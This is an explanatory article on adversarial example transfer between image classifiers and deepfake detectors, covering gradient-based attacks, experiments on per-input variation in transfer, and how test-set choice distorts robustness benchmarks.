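# How the choice of test inputs changes measured adversarial transfer rates, and what this means for robustness benchmarks

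## What a transfer rate measures

An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, that someone has changed slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. An example made to fool one classifier often fools another, even when the two have different designs or learned from different data. This is called transfer, and the transfer rate is the share of adversarial examples made on one classifier that a second classifier gets wrong. Papers usually report it as a percentage in a table, with a row for the first classifier and a column for the second. The rate depends on the starting images as well as the two classifiers.

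### Adversarial examples

A classifier takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. Most image classifiers compute a score for every label and return the label with the highest score. Each possible image can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per pixel value, which the classifier divides into regions with one label each. A decision boundary is the surface between two regions, where the two top scores tie. To make an adversarial example, an attacker slightly changes an ordinary, correctly classified image (the source image) so that it crosses a decision boundary into a region with the wrong label.

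The perturbation budget, written $\epsilon$, is the largest change that the attacker may make. Most transfer studies limit the change to each pixel value separately, which bounds the $L_\infty$ norm of the change. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets each value rise or fall by at most 8. Many transfer experiments allow 16/255.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives a reason why such a small change can be enough. A linear classifier's score is a weighted sum of the pixel values, and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of them. Suppose that each value is scaled to run from 0 to 1 and has a weight of plus or minus 0.001. An attacker who moves every value by 8/255 in the direction of its weight shifts the score by about 4.7. If the direction of each move is chosen at random, the contributions nearly cancel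 and the score typically shifts by about 0.01. Deep networks are not linear, but the paper argues that they behave linearly enough for the same method to work on them.

To push each pixel value in the right direction, the attacker has to know how the classifier's output depends on it. In a white-box attack the attacker has the classifier's full internals and can compute this directly. In a black-box attack the internals are secret, and the attacker can at most submit inputs and read the answers. Transfer offers a way round the secrecy. The attacker computes the adversarial example on a classifier whose internals are available, the surrogate model, and then tries the finished example on the classifier of interest, the target model. (Some papers say "source model" for the surrogate and "victim model" for the target.)

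The criterion for success depends on the attacker's aim. An untargeted attack succeeds if the target model returns any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model returns the specific wrong label the attacker chose beforehand. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020), a survey, cites a large 2017 study in which untargeted examples that transfer were easy to find, but targeted ones rarely kept their chosen label on the target model. For a classifier with only two labels, such as "malware" and "harmless", the two kinds of attack are the same.

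### One transfer attack, step by step

The attack needs a measure of how badly the surrogate does on an image. This is the loss $J(x, y)$, usually the cross-entropy, which for an image $x$ with true label $y$ equals minus the logarithm of the surrogate's probability for $y$. The gradient of the loss, $\nabla_x J$, holds one number per pixel value: positive if raising that value would raise the loss, negative if it would lower it. Goodfellow and his co-authors proposed to keep only the signs of these numbers and to spend the whole budget in one step:

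$$x^{adv} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x, y))$$

This is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, replaced the single large step with many small ones and recomputed the gradient after each:

$$x_0^{adv} = x, \qquad x_{t+1}^{adv} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\{x_t^{adv} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_t^{adv}, y))\}$$

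Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and the clipping function moves any pixel value outside the budget or the range from 0 to 255 to the nearest permitted value. Later papers call this the iterative fast gradient sign method (I-FGSM). Projected gradient descent (PGD) is similar but starts from a random point near the source image instead of the image itself.

*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a recent benchmark, used ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, as the surrogate, with a budget of 16/255, a step of 1.6/255 and ten steps. If a pixel value starts at 120 in a source image that ResNet-50 labels correctly, each step moves it up or down by 1.6, so after ten steps it lies between 104 and 136. It reaches either limit only if the gradient keeps the same sign throughout. Seven steps up and three down, for example, leave it at 126.4.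 Each step also changes all the other pixel values by the same rule. After the tenth step, the experimenter saves the image.

The experimenter then gives the saved image to the target model, say VGG-16, another standard classifier, which has played no part in the computation so far. If VGG-16 returns the true label, the record for this image is 0. If it returns any other label, the record is 1. (In a targeted attack the update runs the other way, down the loss for the chosen label, and the record is 1 only if the target model returns that label.)

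The procedure doesn't ensure that the example fools even the surrogate. Kurakin and his co-authors said so explicitly and called every output of the method an "adversarial image", whether or not it was misclassified. An experimenter therefore has to decide whether to keep the failures, and papers differ on which examples to count in the denominator of the transfer rate.

Small steps are better than one large step at fooling the surrogate but often worse at fooling anything else. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, put this down to overfitting: the iterations lead the image into some odd pocket of the surrogate's decision regions that other models do not share. Their remedy, MI-FGSM, keeps a running total of past gradients and follows the sign of the total:

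$$g_{t+1} = \mu \cdot g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_t^{adv}, y)}{\|\nabla_x J(x_t^{adv}, y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1}^{adv} = x_t^{adv} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})$$

The total starts at zero, and the division puts the gradients of different steps on a common scale. The decay factor $\mu$ sets how much of the previous total is kept at each step. At $\mu = 0$ the method is the same as I-FGSM, and transfer peaked at about $\mu = 1$. Suppose the scaled gradient at one pixel value is +3, +2 and −1 (in some small unit) at three successive steps. I-FGSM moves the value up twice and then down. With $\mu = 1$ the running total is 3, then 5, then 4, so MI-FGSM moves it up all three times. Dong et al. found that successive changes to the image pointed in more similar directions with momentum than without it. They also found that extra iterations steadily lowered the transfer of I-FGSM examples, while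 that of MI-FGSM examples stayed high. MI-FGSM has since become a standard component, and most of the more elaborate attacks that Wang et al. tested build on it by default.

### From single images to a rate

One image gives a 0 or a 1. To get a rate, the experimenter repeats the procedure over a set of source images and averages. Write $D$ for the set of images with their true labels, and $a_s(x)$ for the adversarial example that attack $a$ computes from image $x$ on surrogate $s$. For an untargeted attack on target model $t$ the transfer rate is

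$$R(s, t, a, D) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(x,y) \in D} \mathbf{1}[\,t(a_s(x)) \neq y\,]$$

where the bracket contributes 1 when the target model is wrong and 0 when it is right. Dong and colleagues made examples from 1,000 images on Inception v3 with MI-FGSM and gave them to Inception v4. Inception v4 got 488 of them wrong, so the rate is 48.8%.

The rate changes with each of the four arguments. Swapping the two models in that experiment, so that Inception v4 was the surrogate and Inception v3 the target, gave 65.6%, so the rate is not symmetric. The argument $a$ is the attack with all its settings, including the budget. Result tables tend to leave out the last argument, $D$. The main table of Dong and his co-authors lists surrogates and attacks down the side and target models across the top, and the images appear only in the description of the set-up. The benchmark of Wang and colleagues uses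 the same layout. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) also leaves the data out of its notation, writing the success rate with a superscript for the attack and subscripts for the two detectors.

Formal definitions of transferability have often been more careful about inputs than reported results have. In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) wrote transferability as $\Omega_X(f, f')$, where $f$ is the surrogate, $f'$ is the target, and $X$ is a set of inputs that should represent the models' task. (As printed, $\Omega_X$ is the number of inputs on which the target's answer changes, although they later call it a rate.) Their result matrices omit the subscript and identify each cell by a pair of models. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a review of attacks and defences, defines the success rate as an expectation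 over inputs drawn from a distribution, and counts only the cases in which both models err. That expectation is over a whole population of inputs, while an experiment averages over the few hundred or few thousand that someone selected.

Some experiments vary the data explicitly. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), a study on medical images, tests 3,500 combinations of dataset, budget, surrogate model, target model and attack.

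### Ranking attacks, judging defences, estimating risk

Researchers put transfer rates to three main uses, and $D$ could matter differently to each.

Most papers use transfer rates to rank attacks. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) drew 1,000 random test images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and kept the adversarial examples that fooled the surrogate. They measured transfer between two copies of Inception v3 that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training examples. The rates were 56% for FGSM, 46% for I-FGSM and 13% for an iterative attack that targets the surrogate's least likely label. They concluded that one-step attacks such as FGSM are the best choice against a black box. A year later, Dong and his co-authors overturned that advice with MI-FGSM, which adds momentum to I-FGSM.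 From Inception v3 to Inception v4, they measured transfer rates of 28.2% for FGSM, 22.8% for I-FGSM and 48.8% for MI-FGSM.

Ranking attacks this way attributes differences in transfer rate to the attacks themselves, which is reasonable only if everything else stays the same. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) warns that the common protocol with a single undefended ResNet-50 can overestimate how well an attack transfers, because a different choice of surrogate can also produce high rates.

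Researchers also use transfer rates as evidence that a defence works. Goodfellow and his co-authors used adversarial training, in which a network learns partly from adversarial examples, to train a classifier of handwritten digits. Examples made on the original network fooled the new one 19.6% of the time, while examples made on the new network fooled the original 40.9% of the time, and they took the difference as a sign of greater robustness. Such evidence can depend heavily on how the examples are made. Dong and his co-authors tested a version of Inception v3 trained on adversarial examples from several other models. MI-FGSM examples from a single ordinary Inception v3 fooled the defended model 15.2% of the time. Examples computed on six surrogates at once, with twenty steps instead of ten, fooled it 40.3% of the time.

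The highest-stakes use of a transfer rate is estimating the risk to a system whose internals are secret. Papernot and colleagues attacked classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google. They sent each service 800 queries, trained a simple surrogate on the answers, and used it to make adversarial examples. Amazon's classifier got 96.19% of them wrong and Google's got 88.94% wrong. The deepfake study is more pessimistic. For each detector, it lets the attacker use any other detector in the pool as the surrogate, and it treats the result as the worst case within that pool. It counts only manipulated images that the detector caught before the attack, because a deepfake detector's job is to catch manipulated images.

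A risk estimate needs the absolute transfer rate to be about right for the system and inputs that matter. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026), which tests commercial models that take both images and text, cautions that results for one version of a model do not measure other versions in the same family. The same caution applies to inputs, since a rate measured on 1,000 ImageNet photographs may not hold for the pictures an attacker would send.

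A ranking of attacks can tolerate more change in the test images than a risk estimate can. If a new set of images raised every attack's rate by ten points, the risk estimate would be off by ten points, but the order would stay the same. The order can change when the images raise one attack's rate more than another's, and a small difference is enough when the rates are close. In Wang et al.'s benchmark, which averages over the surrogate itself, seven other classifiers and five defences, four attacks have rates between 52.7% and 54.7%. The order of defences can change too, at least when the attack changes. In the same benchmark, examples from I-FGSM fooled one denoising defence, HGD, less often than another, DiffPure (5.9% against 8.7%). With MI-FGSM the order reversed, at 17.9% for HGD and 13.3% for DiffPure.

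We cannot tell from published tables alone whether changing the images has the same effect. MI-FGSM beat FGSM by 20.6 points in the 2017 experiment, which transferred attacks from Inception v3 to Inception v4. In the 2026 benchmark, from ResNet-50 to VGG-16, it won by 3.3 points (57.9% against 54.6%). Both experiments used 1,000 ImageNet-style images, a budget of 16 and, for MI-FGSM, ten steps. But they used different models as well as different images, so either could explain the smaller gap. Isolating the effect of the images requires holding $s$, $t$ and $a$ fixed, changing only $D$, and measuring how much $R$ changes and whether the ranking of attacks or defences changes too.

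## Why one pair of classifiers can have many transfer rates

*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) puts the share of adversarial examples that transfer between a few percent and almost 100%, depending on the two models, the dataset and other factors. The rate can also change, for less obvious reasons, when the models and the attack stay the same and only the test inputs differ. Katzir and Elovici (2021) gave a reason for this in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* and tested it on several hundred classifiers.

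### Transfer and decision boundaries

Earlier explanations compared the two classifiers as wholes. Papernot and his co-authors suggested that examples transfer because different models have similar decision boundaries, and *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) reported that these boundaries align well. This explanation doesn't fit two facts well. Transfer rates depend on which model is the source, as swapping Inception v3 and Inception v4 showed, whereas similarity is symmetric. Targeted attacks also transfer less often than untargeted ones, but if two models had the same boundaries, they would give an adversarial example the same wrong label, and both kinds of attack would transfer equally often.

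Katzir and Elovici looked at one example at a time instead. Let $x$ be the source input, $x'$ the adversarial example, $f_S$ the surrogate and $f_T$ the target. The example fools the surrogate, so $f_S(x') \neq f_S(x)$, which means that $x$ and $x'$ lie on different sides of one of the surrogate's decision boundaries. The example transfers if and only if

$$f_T(x') \neq f_T(x),$$

that is, if and only if the two points also lie on different sides of one of the target's boundaries. The design and training of the models matter only because they determine where the boundaries run, and the position of the boundaries elsewhere makes no difference to this example.

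This does little more than restate the definitions, but if the result is determined separately for each input, a transfer rate is just a count of those results over the chosen inputs. Katzir and Elovici concluded that different test points could give vastly different rates for the same two models. The criterion compares the target's answers before and after the attack, whereas the rate $R$ compares the answer after the attack with the true label. The two agree when the target labels the source input correctly, which *TRS* (2021) requires in its definition of transfer.

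They based this conclusion on the claim that each example's transfer "is independent of all others", but independence alone does not support it. If every example independently had a 40% chance of transferring, almost any set of 1,000 inputs would give a rate within about three points of 40%. For the rate to depend on the test set, inputs have to differ in how likely they are to transfer. If half of all inputs were easy, with a 70% chance of transferring, and half were hard, with a 10% chance, the average would still be 40%. But a set with four easy inputs for every hard one would give 58%, and a set with the opposite mix would give 22%.

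Results from a single target model cannot show whether some inputs generally transfer more readily than others. Each example either fools the target or does not, so whenever the transfer rate is between 0% and 100%, anyone who has seen the results can pick a set of inputs with a rate of 0% or 100%. Being able to do this is not evidence about the inputs themselves. It would matter much more if certain inputs transferred readily to many different targets, because a dataset or filter could then favour those inputs without anyone looking at the results. Testing this takes many targets.

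### One surrogate and a hundred targets

The first of the four experiments used MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Katzir and Elovici trained one convolutional network, a standard kind of image classifier, as the surrogate. They drew 1,000 test images and made 100 different adversarial examples from each. Then they trained another 100 networks as targets, using the same design, training method and training data as the surrogate and changing only the random initial weights. For each of the 100,000 examples, they recorded the share of targets it fooled.

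On average, an example fooled 8% of the targets. Targeted transfer, which here requires the target to give the same wrong label as the surrogate, averaged 2%. Examples from most source images fooled few targets or none, while those from a very small number of images fooled 80% or more on average. The share of targets fooled had a standard deviation of 0.18 over all 100,000 examples, but the standard deviation among the 100 examples made from a single image averaged only 0.02.

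The second experiment repeated the first with a larger network, VGG-19, on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour images in ten classes. It used 100 source images, again with 100 examples each and 100 targets. The average example fooled 36% of the targets (23% in the targeted sense). The standard deviation was 0.45 overall and averaged 0.19 among examples from the same source image.

These figures give a rough idea of how much of the variation comes from the choice of source image and how much from the choice of perturbation. Variances (squared standard deviations) add up:

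$$\sigma^2_{\text{total}} = \mathrm{Var}(\mu_p) + \overline{\sigma_p^2}$$

Here $\mu_p$ is the average share of targets fooled by the examples from source image $p$, and $\sigma_p$ is the standard deviation of that share across those examples. The first term is the variance between source images, and the second is the average variance within them. On MNIST the second term is about 1% of the total ($0.02^2 / 0.18^2$), so roughly 99% of the variance is between images. On CIFAR-10 the second term is about 18% ($0.19^2 / 0.45^2$), so about 82% is between images.

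This split is approximate, and the between-image shares are upper limits, because Katzir and Elovici published the average of the standard deviations. Squaring that average gives a smaller number than averaging the squares whenever the standard deviations differ between images. A share between 0 and 1 cannot have a standard deviation above 0.5, so even in the worst case, where a few images have very mixed results and the rest have no variation, the between-image part is at least about 69% on MNIST and 53% on CIFAR-10.

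The choice of source image therefore accounts for more than half of the variation in both experiments, and probably for nearly all of it on MNIST. This supports the conclusion about test sets but contradicts the claim of independence, at least in the statistical sense, because examples from the same image tend to succeed or fail together. As a result, 100 examples from one image narrow the error bar far less than 100 examples from 100 images do.

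The perturbation still matters, especially on CIFAR-10. For some source images, the typical adversarial example fooled many targets, but other examples from the same image fooled far fewer. A target's decision boundary can be close to an image in one direction and far from it in another.

### Changing the surrogate or the type of target

In their third experiment, Katzir and Elovici trained two VGG-19 surrogates that differed only in their initial weights. They attacked both with identical settings, paired each example made on one with its counterpart from the other, and tested each pair on the same 100 targets. The two examples had the same result in 80% of cases, but most of this agreement came from pairs in which neither example fooled any target. Among pairs in which at least one example fooled at least one target, agreement fell to 27%. For targeted transfer, it fell from 82% to 14%.

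The 27% should be treated with some caution because it is hard to reconcile with the second experiment. If the discarded pairs all count as agreements within the 80%, little more than a quarter of the pairs remained, and the average untargeted transfer rate could have been at most about 17%. The average in the second experiment was 36%, with the same network design and dataset. The third experiment used a new draw of 100 source images, but a new draw would not usually produce so large a gap, and Katzir and Elovici do not comment on it.

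Other work also finds that different surrogates succeed on different inputs. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* reports that one attack had an average success rate of 7.21% across single surrogates, but 91.90% when an input counted as a success if the example from any surrogate fooled the target. The paper attributes this to different surrogates exposing "complementary subsets" of the target's inputs. The surrogates were different detectors, not copies of one network, and an attacker without feedback from the target could not know which surrogate to use for which input.

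The fourth experiment changed the targets. Katzir and Elovici took a neural network as the surrogate on MNIST, as in the first experiment, but used 100 random forests as targets. A random forest classifies an input by a vote among many decision trees, each of which applies a series of yes-or-no tests. The average example fooled 74% of the forests, although the attacker now knew less about the targets than in the first experiment. (The text describes these results as targeted, but the figure of 0.08 that it gives for comparison is the untargeted mean of the first experiment.)

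| Targets | Mean share fooled | Standard deviation within a source image (average) | Standard deviation overall | Variance between source images (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks, MNIST | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 69–99% |
| VGG-19 networks, CIFAR-10 | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.45 | 53–82% |
| Random forests, MNIST | 0.74 | 0.13 | 0.37 | 53–88% |

The correlation between an example's success against the neural networks and its success against the forests was 0.24, on a scale where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. Katzir and Elovici took this to mean that the two are practically independent. That seems too strong, because with such different averages the correlation could not have been much higher. Let $X$ be the share of networks that an example fools and $Y$ the share of forests. Since $Y$ is never above 1, the average of $XY$ cannot exceed the average of $X$, so

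$$\mathrm{corr}(X, Y) \leq \frac{0.08 \times (1 - 0.74)}{0.18 \times 0.37} \approx 0.31.$$

The observed 0.24 is about three quarters of the way to this ceiling. The same figures imply that an example that fools one of the networks also fools about 94% of the forests, compared with 74% for the average example. But an example that fools one of the forests has only about a 10% chance of fooling a network, compared with 8% for the average example.

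Whether an input is easy therefore depends partly on the target. On these figures, inputs that are easy against the neural networks are nearly always easy against the forests, but most inputs that are easy against the forests are hard against the networks. A test set that gives a high transfer rate on one target can give a very low rate on another, and inputs selected as "hard" from results on one model may not be hard against another.

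### Examples that stop at the boundary

The experiments used an unusual attack, HopSkipJump, which probably affects the measured transfer rates a good deal. It starts from the source image and a second image of another class, and searches along the line between them for the point where the surrogate's label changes. It then works out the direction of the boundary at that point, takes a small step away from the boundary and searches again. After many rounds, it reaches a crossing point close to the source image. Katzir and Elovici chose this attack because it can produce many different examples from one image, and because those examples lie very close to the surrogate's boundary.

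An example that stops just past the surrogate's boundary fails to fool a target whose boundary is slightly further out. Suppose the surrogate's boundary lies at a distance of 10 from a source image in some direction, and the boundaries of five targets lie at 9, 11, 12, 14 and 19. An example that stops at 10.1 fools one of the five targets. PGD keeps raising the loss after it crosses the surrogate's boundary, and if its budget allows a distance of 16, it fools four. An attack that minimizes the perturbation also searches for places where the surrogate's boundary is especially close, so the boundaries of other networks tend to be further away there.

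This may be why the MNIST rate was as low as 8% between networks of identical design. Kurakin and colleagues measured a 56% transfer rate between their two copies of Inception v3, using FGSM with a budget of 16/255. *D-CAPTCHA++* (2024), a study of attacks on audio deepfake detection, relies on an earlier finding that examples are more likely to transfer when the surrogate misclassifies them with higher confidence.

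Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, examined the effect of the budget more directly. They attacked a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, then measured how much each successful example changed the average output of four other networks that differed from the first only in their random starting point. With small budgets, a sizeable share of the examples hardly affected the other networks, but above a certain budget most examples affected them. They interpret the examples with little effect on the other networks as exploiting a flaw in one set of weights, and the rest as altering patterns in the data that all the networks have learned to use.

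Crawford and colleagues also cite work in which networks with different random starting points learned very similar decision boundaries, but Katzir and Elovici call the position of the boundary "somewhat chaotic". Both can be right, since boundaries could have similar broad shapes but differ in detail, and HopSkipJump is sensitive to the detail.

The four experiments used small images and only two neural network designs, so we shouldn't expect the 8% and 36%, or the exact split of variance, to carry over to attacks with a budget of 8/255 or 16/255 on large photographs. Differences between inputs persist on ImageNet under PGD, though, and the best evidence comes from attempts to predict which examples will transfer.

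### Predicting which examples will transfer

Katzir and Elovici were mainly interested in the threat from transfer attacks, which they thought researchers had exaggerated. They described someone who wants to pass through an airport without being recognised by its cameras. He can test his disguise on a surrogate face-recognition system but not on the airport's own. Even an 80% chance of success would leave him with a 20% risk of detection, which would be too high for him. They concluded that transfer is "not much of a threat to real-world systems" because nobody can know in advance whether a particular example will fool a particular unknown model. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) later cited their paper as showing that the practical implications of transfer are often overstated.

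Certainty seems out of reach, but an attacker can do much better than the average rate because inputs differ in how well they transfer. Katzir and Elovici read the larger spread among the random forests as a sign that transfer to them is harder to predict, but a larger spread does not imply this. If every example fooled exactly half of the targets, the spread would be zero, yet a prediction for any one target would be no better than a coin toss. The spread would be as large as possible if half of the examples fooled every target and the rest fooled none, and one trial on a similar model would then show whether an example transfers.

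Their own figures suggest that such a trial would help a lot. Let $v$ be the share of targets that an example fools, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. If an example has fooled one target picked at random, the chance that it fools another is about

$$\frac{E[v^2]}{E[v]} = \frac{\sigma^2 + \mu^2}{\mu}.$$

This gives 0.49 on MNIST, against an average of 0.08, and 0.92 on CIFAR-10, against an average of 0.36. The attacker in these experiments knows the target's design and training data, so he could train a second network himself and keep only the examples that also fool it. The 0.49 and 0.92 are estimates from rounded figures, and the CIFAR-10 estimate is less certain because it is unclear how the second and third experiments relate. Both estimates also assume that the attacker's extra network resembles the target as closely as the targets resemble each other.

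*Hybrid Batch Attacks* (2019) had already shown that an attacker can pick out promising inputs. The target was a CIFAR-10 classifier trained to resist adversarial examples, and the attacker had 1,000 source images and three ordinary models. He ranked the images by how many of his own models the attack fooled and how few PGD steps the attack needed, then tried them on the target in that order. He needed 20.4 queries on average to find ten examples that transferred, compared with 100.8 when he tried the images in random order. The transfer rate was therefore about 49% among the images he tried first and about 10% among images in general. When he used two adversarially trained models instead, the first example he tried transferred in all five runs.

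The most direct reply came from Levy, Amit and colleagues (2022), in *Ranking the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, a paper that Elovici co-wrote. It accepts that a definite answer is "impossible" for an unknown target and asks for the probability instead. The attacker makes the examples on one surrogate and then tries them on $n$ further models of his own. Each example gets the score

$$S(x') = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \left(1 - p_j(y \mid x')\right),$$

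where $p_j(y \mid x')$ is the probability that model $j$ gives to the true label. If three models give the true label probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, the score is 0.7. The attacker then uses the examples with the highest scores. Counting how many models an example fools would be simpler, but with only a few models it would leave many ties.

Levy and colleagues tested the method with PGD on four datasets and five network designs. They removed source images that were misclassified before the attack, and in nearly all cases the attacker's models differed in design from the target. One pair on ImageNet, tested with a budget of 4/255, had ResNet-18 as the surrogate and Swin-S, a very different type of network, as the target. The transfer rate for this pair was 19.6% over all images, 74.8% among the top-ranked 20% of examples, and 95.1% among the top 5%. The rate among the bottom 80% was therefore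 only about 6%. The surrogate, target, attack and dataset were the same throughout, and the examples were chosen without consulting the target.

These results partly support the pessimism of the 2021 paper. Levy and colleagues also tried ranking images with the surrogate alone, either by its confidence on the unchanged image or by how much random noise changed that confidence. These rankings were useful in only 45 of 100 combinations of models, and then only for choosing the single best image. The method with extra models did less well on a small dataset of road signs. The transfer rate from ResNet-18 to Swin-S was 2.6% overall and 36.8% among the top 5% of ranked examples. A perfect ranking would have reached 52.6% in that top 5%.

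Crawford and colleagues found a possible way to check, without a second model, whether an adversarial example will transfer. They made examples designed not to transfer, then applied the random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes used in the network's training. About 86% of these examples returned to their original label, whereas about 95% of ordinary PGD examples kept their wrong label. The check works only for networks trained with such changes and depends on how strong the changes are.

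How much an attacker gains also depends on whether he can choose the source image. Someone who wants to get any one of many malicious files past a virus scanner can pick the most promising one. The man at the airport must use his own face, so he can choose only among perturbations of it. Levy and colleagues simulated this second case by making 27 perturbations of each image and picking the one with the highest score. The transfer rate improved, but less than when the attacker could choose among images, as one would expect if most of the variation lies between source images.

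When an attacker can choose which inputs to use, an average over all test inputs understates the risk. Levy and colleagues therefore recommend that defenders measure the transfer rate over the $k$ examples an attacker would rank highest. For the ImageNet pair above, setting $k$ to 5% of the examples would raise the reported rate from 19.6% to 95.1%.

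## Choosing the dataset the inputs are drawn from

The first choice in measuring a transfer rate is which population of inputs it should describe. If the rate is meant to measure the risk to a photo-sharing site, the population is the pictures that attackers would upload, which may be phone snapshots, screenshots or drawings. Researchers who rank attacks often have no population in mind beyond the images that other papers use. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, the organisers' report on a 2017 contest, points out that the standard machine learning practice of drawing test inputs from the training distribution fails here, because an attacker can send inputs from a distribution that the defender doesn't know.

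Researchers who report results "across datasets" may have run any of three different experiments:

- They keep the trained models and attack them on new images. In $R(s, t, a, D)$ only $D$ changes, so a difference in the rate comes from the images.
- They train new models on the new data and attack those. Now $s$ and $t$ change along with $D$, and the difference can come from any of them.
- They train the surrogate on different data from the target. This changes $s$, while the test images can stay the same, and the difference shows how much an attacker loses by not having the target's training data.

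Katzir and Elovici's average transfer rates of 8% on MNIST and 36% on CIFAR-10 do not show that CIFAR-10 images are easier to attack, because the networks differed as well as the images.

### New images for the same models

Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026), in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, tested the same models on images from two datasets. They trained five deepfake detectors on FaceForensics++, which contains real faces and fakes from four forgery methods. They computed adversarial examples on each detector with a budget of 9/255 and tried them on the other four, first with faces from FaceForensics++ and then with faces from Celeb-DF-V2, whose fakes all come from one face-swapping method that FaceForensics++ does not include. They used FGSM, a four-step PGD, and FPBA, an attack for deepfake detectors that works on both an image's frequency content and its pixel values.

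| Attack | Other detectors, FaceForensics++ | Other detectors, Celeb-DF-V2 | Same detector, FaceForensics++ | Same detector, Celeb-DF-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 89.8% | 66.7% | 99.6% | 65.1% |
| FPBA | 59.9% | 51.5% | 85.8% | 45.5% |
| FGSM | 56.5% | 49.2% | 71.7% | 48.4% |

Each figure is the share of attacked images that the target got wrong, averaged over the detectors. With the same detectors and attack settings, PGD's transfer rate fell by 23 points and FGSM's by 7. The three attacks kept their order between detectors, but PGD's lead over FGSM shrank from 33 points to about 18.

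The true effect of the images on PGD may be larger than 23 points. The detectors were much worse on Celeb-DF-V2 before any attack. Their average AUC, which is the chance that a detector scores a random fake as more suspicious than a random real face, was 95.4% on FaceForensics++ and 79.8% on Celeb-DF-V2. The success rate includes images that the target would have got wrong anyway, a matter of the denominator, and there are more of these on Celeb-DF-V2. Suppose that the clean error was 10% on the first dataset and 25% on the second, and that every such image stayed wrong under attack. Then PGD fooled the target on 88.7% of the images it had right on FaceForensics++ and 55.6% on Celeb-DF-V2, a fall of 33 points. (The 10% and 25% are only for illustration, since an AUC does not determine an error rate.)

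The right-hand half of the table makes the result harder to interpret. An attacker with full access to an undefended network normally succeeds on almost any image, as PGD did on FaceForensics++. On Celeb-DF-V2, however, PGD fooled the detector it was computed on only 65.1% of the time, and Serrano and colleagues do not explain why. Those examples fooled other detectors about as often. The lower transfer rate may therefore mean that the attack produced weaker examples from these faces, perhaps because of some difference in how the images were prepared, rather than that the detectors disagree more about them.

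Serrano and colleagues call the Celeb-DF-V2 results "cross-dataset" and conclude that attackers do not need access to the defender's data distribution. Their experiment can't show this, because every surrogate was trained on the same dataset as its target, and an attacker without that dataset would have a different surrogate.

The choice of test images mattered even more for judging defences. In their most thorough version of adversarial training, Serrano and colleagues trained the detectors on examples made with all three attacks on all five designs. This cut the average transfer rate from 68.7% to 6.2% on FaceForensics++, but on Celeb-DF-V2 the rate rose from 55.8% to 57.0%. Someone who tested the defence only on FaceForensics++ would therefore think it had nearly solved the problem. The paper also reports an average relative reduction of 2.0% for Celeb-DF-V2, so whether the defence helped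 there at all depends on how one averages. Errors on clean images don't explain the high rate on Celeb-DF-V2, since the AUC there rose slightly, to 82.9%. Serrano and colleagues suspect that the retrained detectors had overfitted to the traces that the attacks leave on the training data.

Celeb-DF-V2 differs from FaceForensics++ in the people, the forgery method and the clean error. A narrower experiment would attack the same models on a second sample of the same kind of image. CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNet-V2 would suit this because their creators followed the collection procedures of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet as closely as they could. Classifiers make more mistakes on these newer sets than on the originals, so the experiment would still need to report the clean error beside the transfer rate. Another narrow experiment could compare transfer rates on a model's training images and on held-out images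 from the same source. Networks tend to be more confident on images they have trained on, so a rate measured on a mix of the two could understate transfer on new inputs.

### New training data as well

When models are also trained on the new data, even a change that a human would hardly notice can greatly affect their measured robustness. In *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019) altered MNIST and CIFAR-10 while keeping each image's content recognisable. They trained one network normally and another adversarially on each altered version, then tested both on that version. They measured robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under a PGD attack with full access to the model.

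MNIST digits are almost purely black and white, so Ding and colleagues made them less so. Their smoothing operation blurs the image and then keeps, at each pixel, the brighter of the blurred and the original value, which gives the digit a soft grey edge. They also made a version with every value rounded to 0 or 1. CIFAR-10 photographs have many middling values, so there they went the other way and pushed values towards the extremes. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and a saturation level $p$, a value $x$ becomes

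$$\hat{x} = \mathrm{sign}(2x - 1)\,\frac{|2x - 1|^{2/p}}{2} + \frac{1}{2}.$$

At $p = 2$ values stay the same. At $p = 16$ a value of 0.6 becomes about 0.91 and 0.4 becomes about 0.09, so the contrast between them becomes much stronger.

| Version of the data | Accuracy, normal training | Accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rounded to 0 or 1 | 98.5% | 98.9% | 98.1% |
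| MNIST, original | 99.3% | 99.2% | 95.1% |
| MNIST, strongest smoothing | 99.0% | 97.9% | 83.1% |
| CIFAR-10, saturation level 1 | 93.8% | 77.5% | 33.0% |
| CIFAR-10, original | 95.0% | 85.4% | 43.2% |
| CIFAR-10, saturation level 16 | 92.9% | 79.9% | 79.4% |

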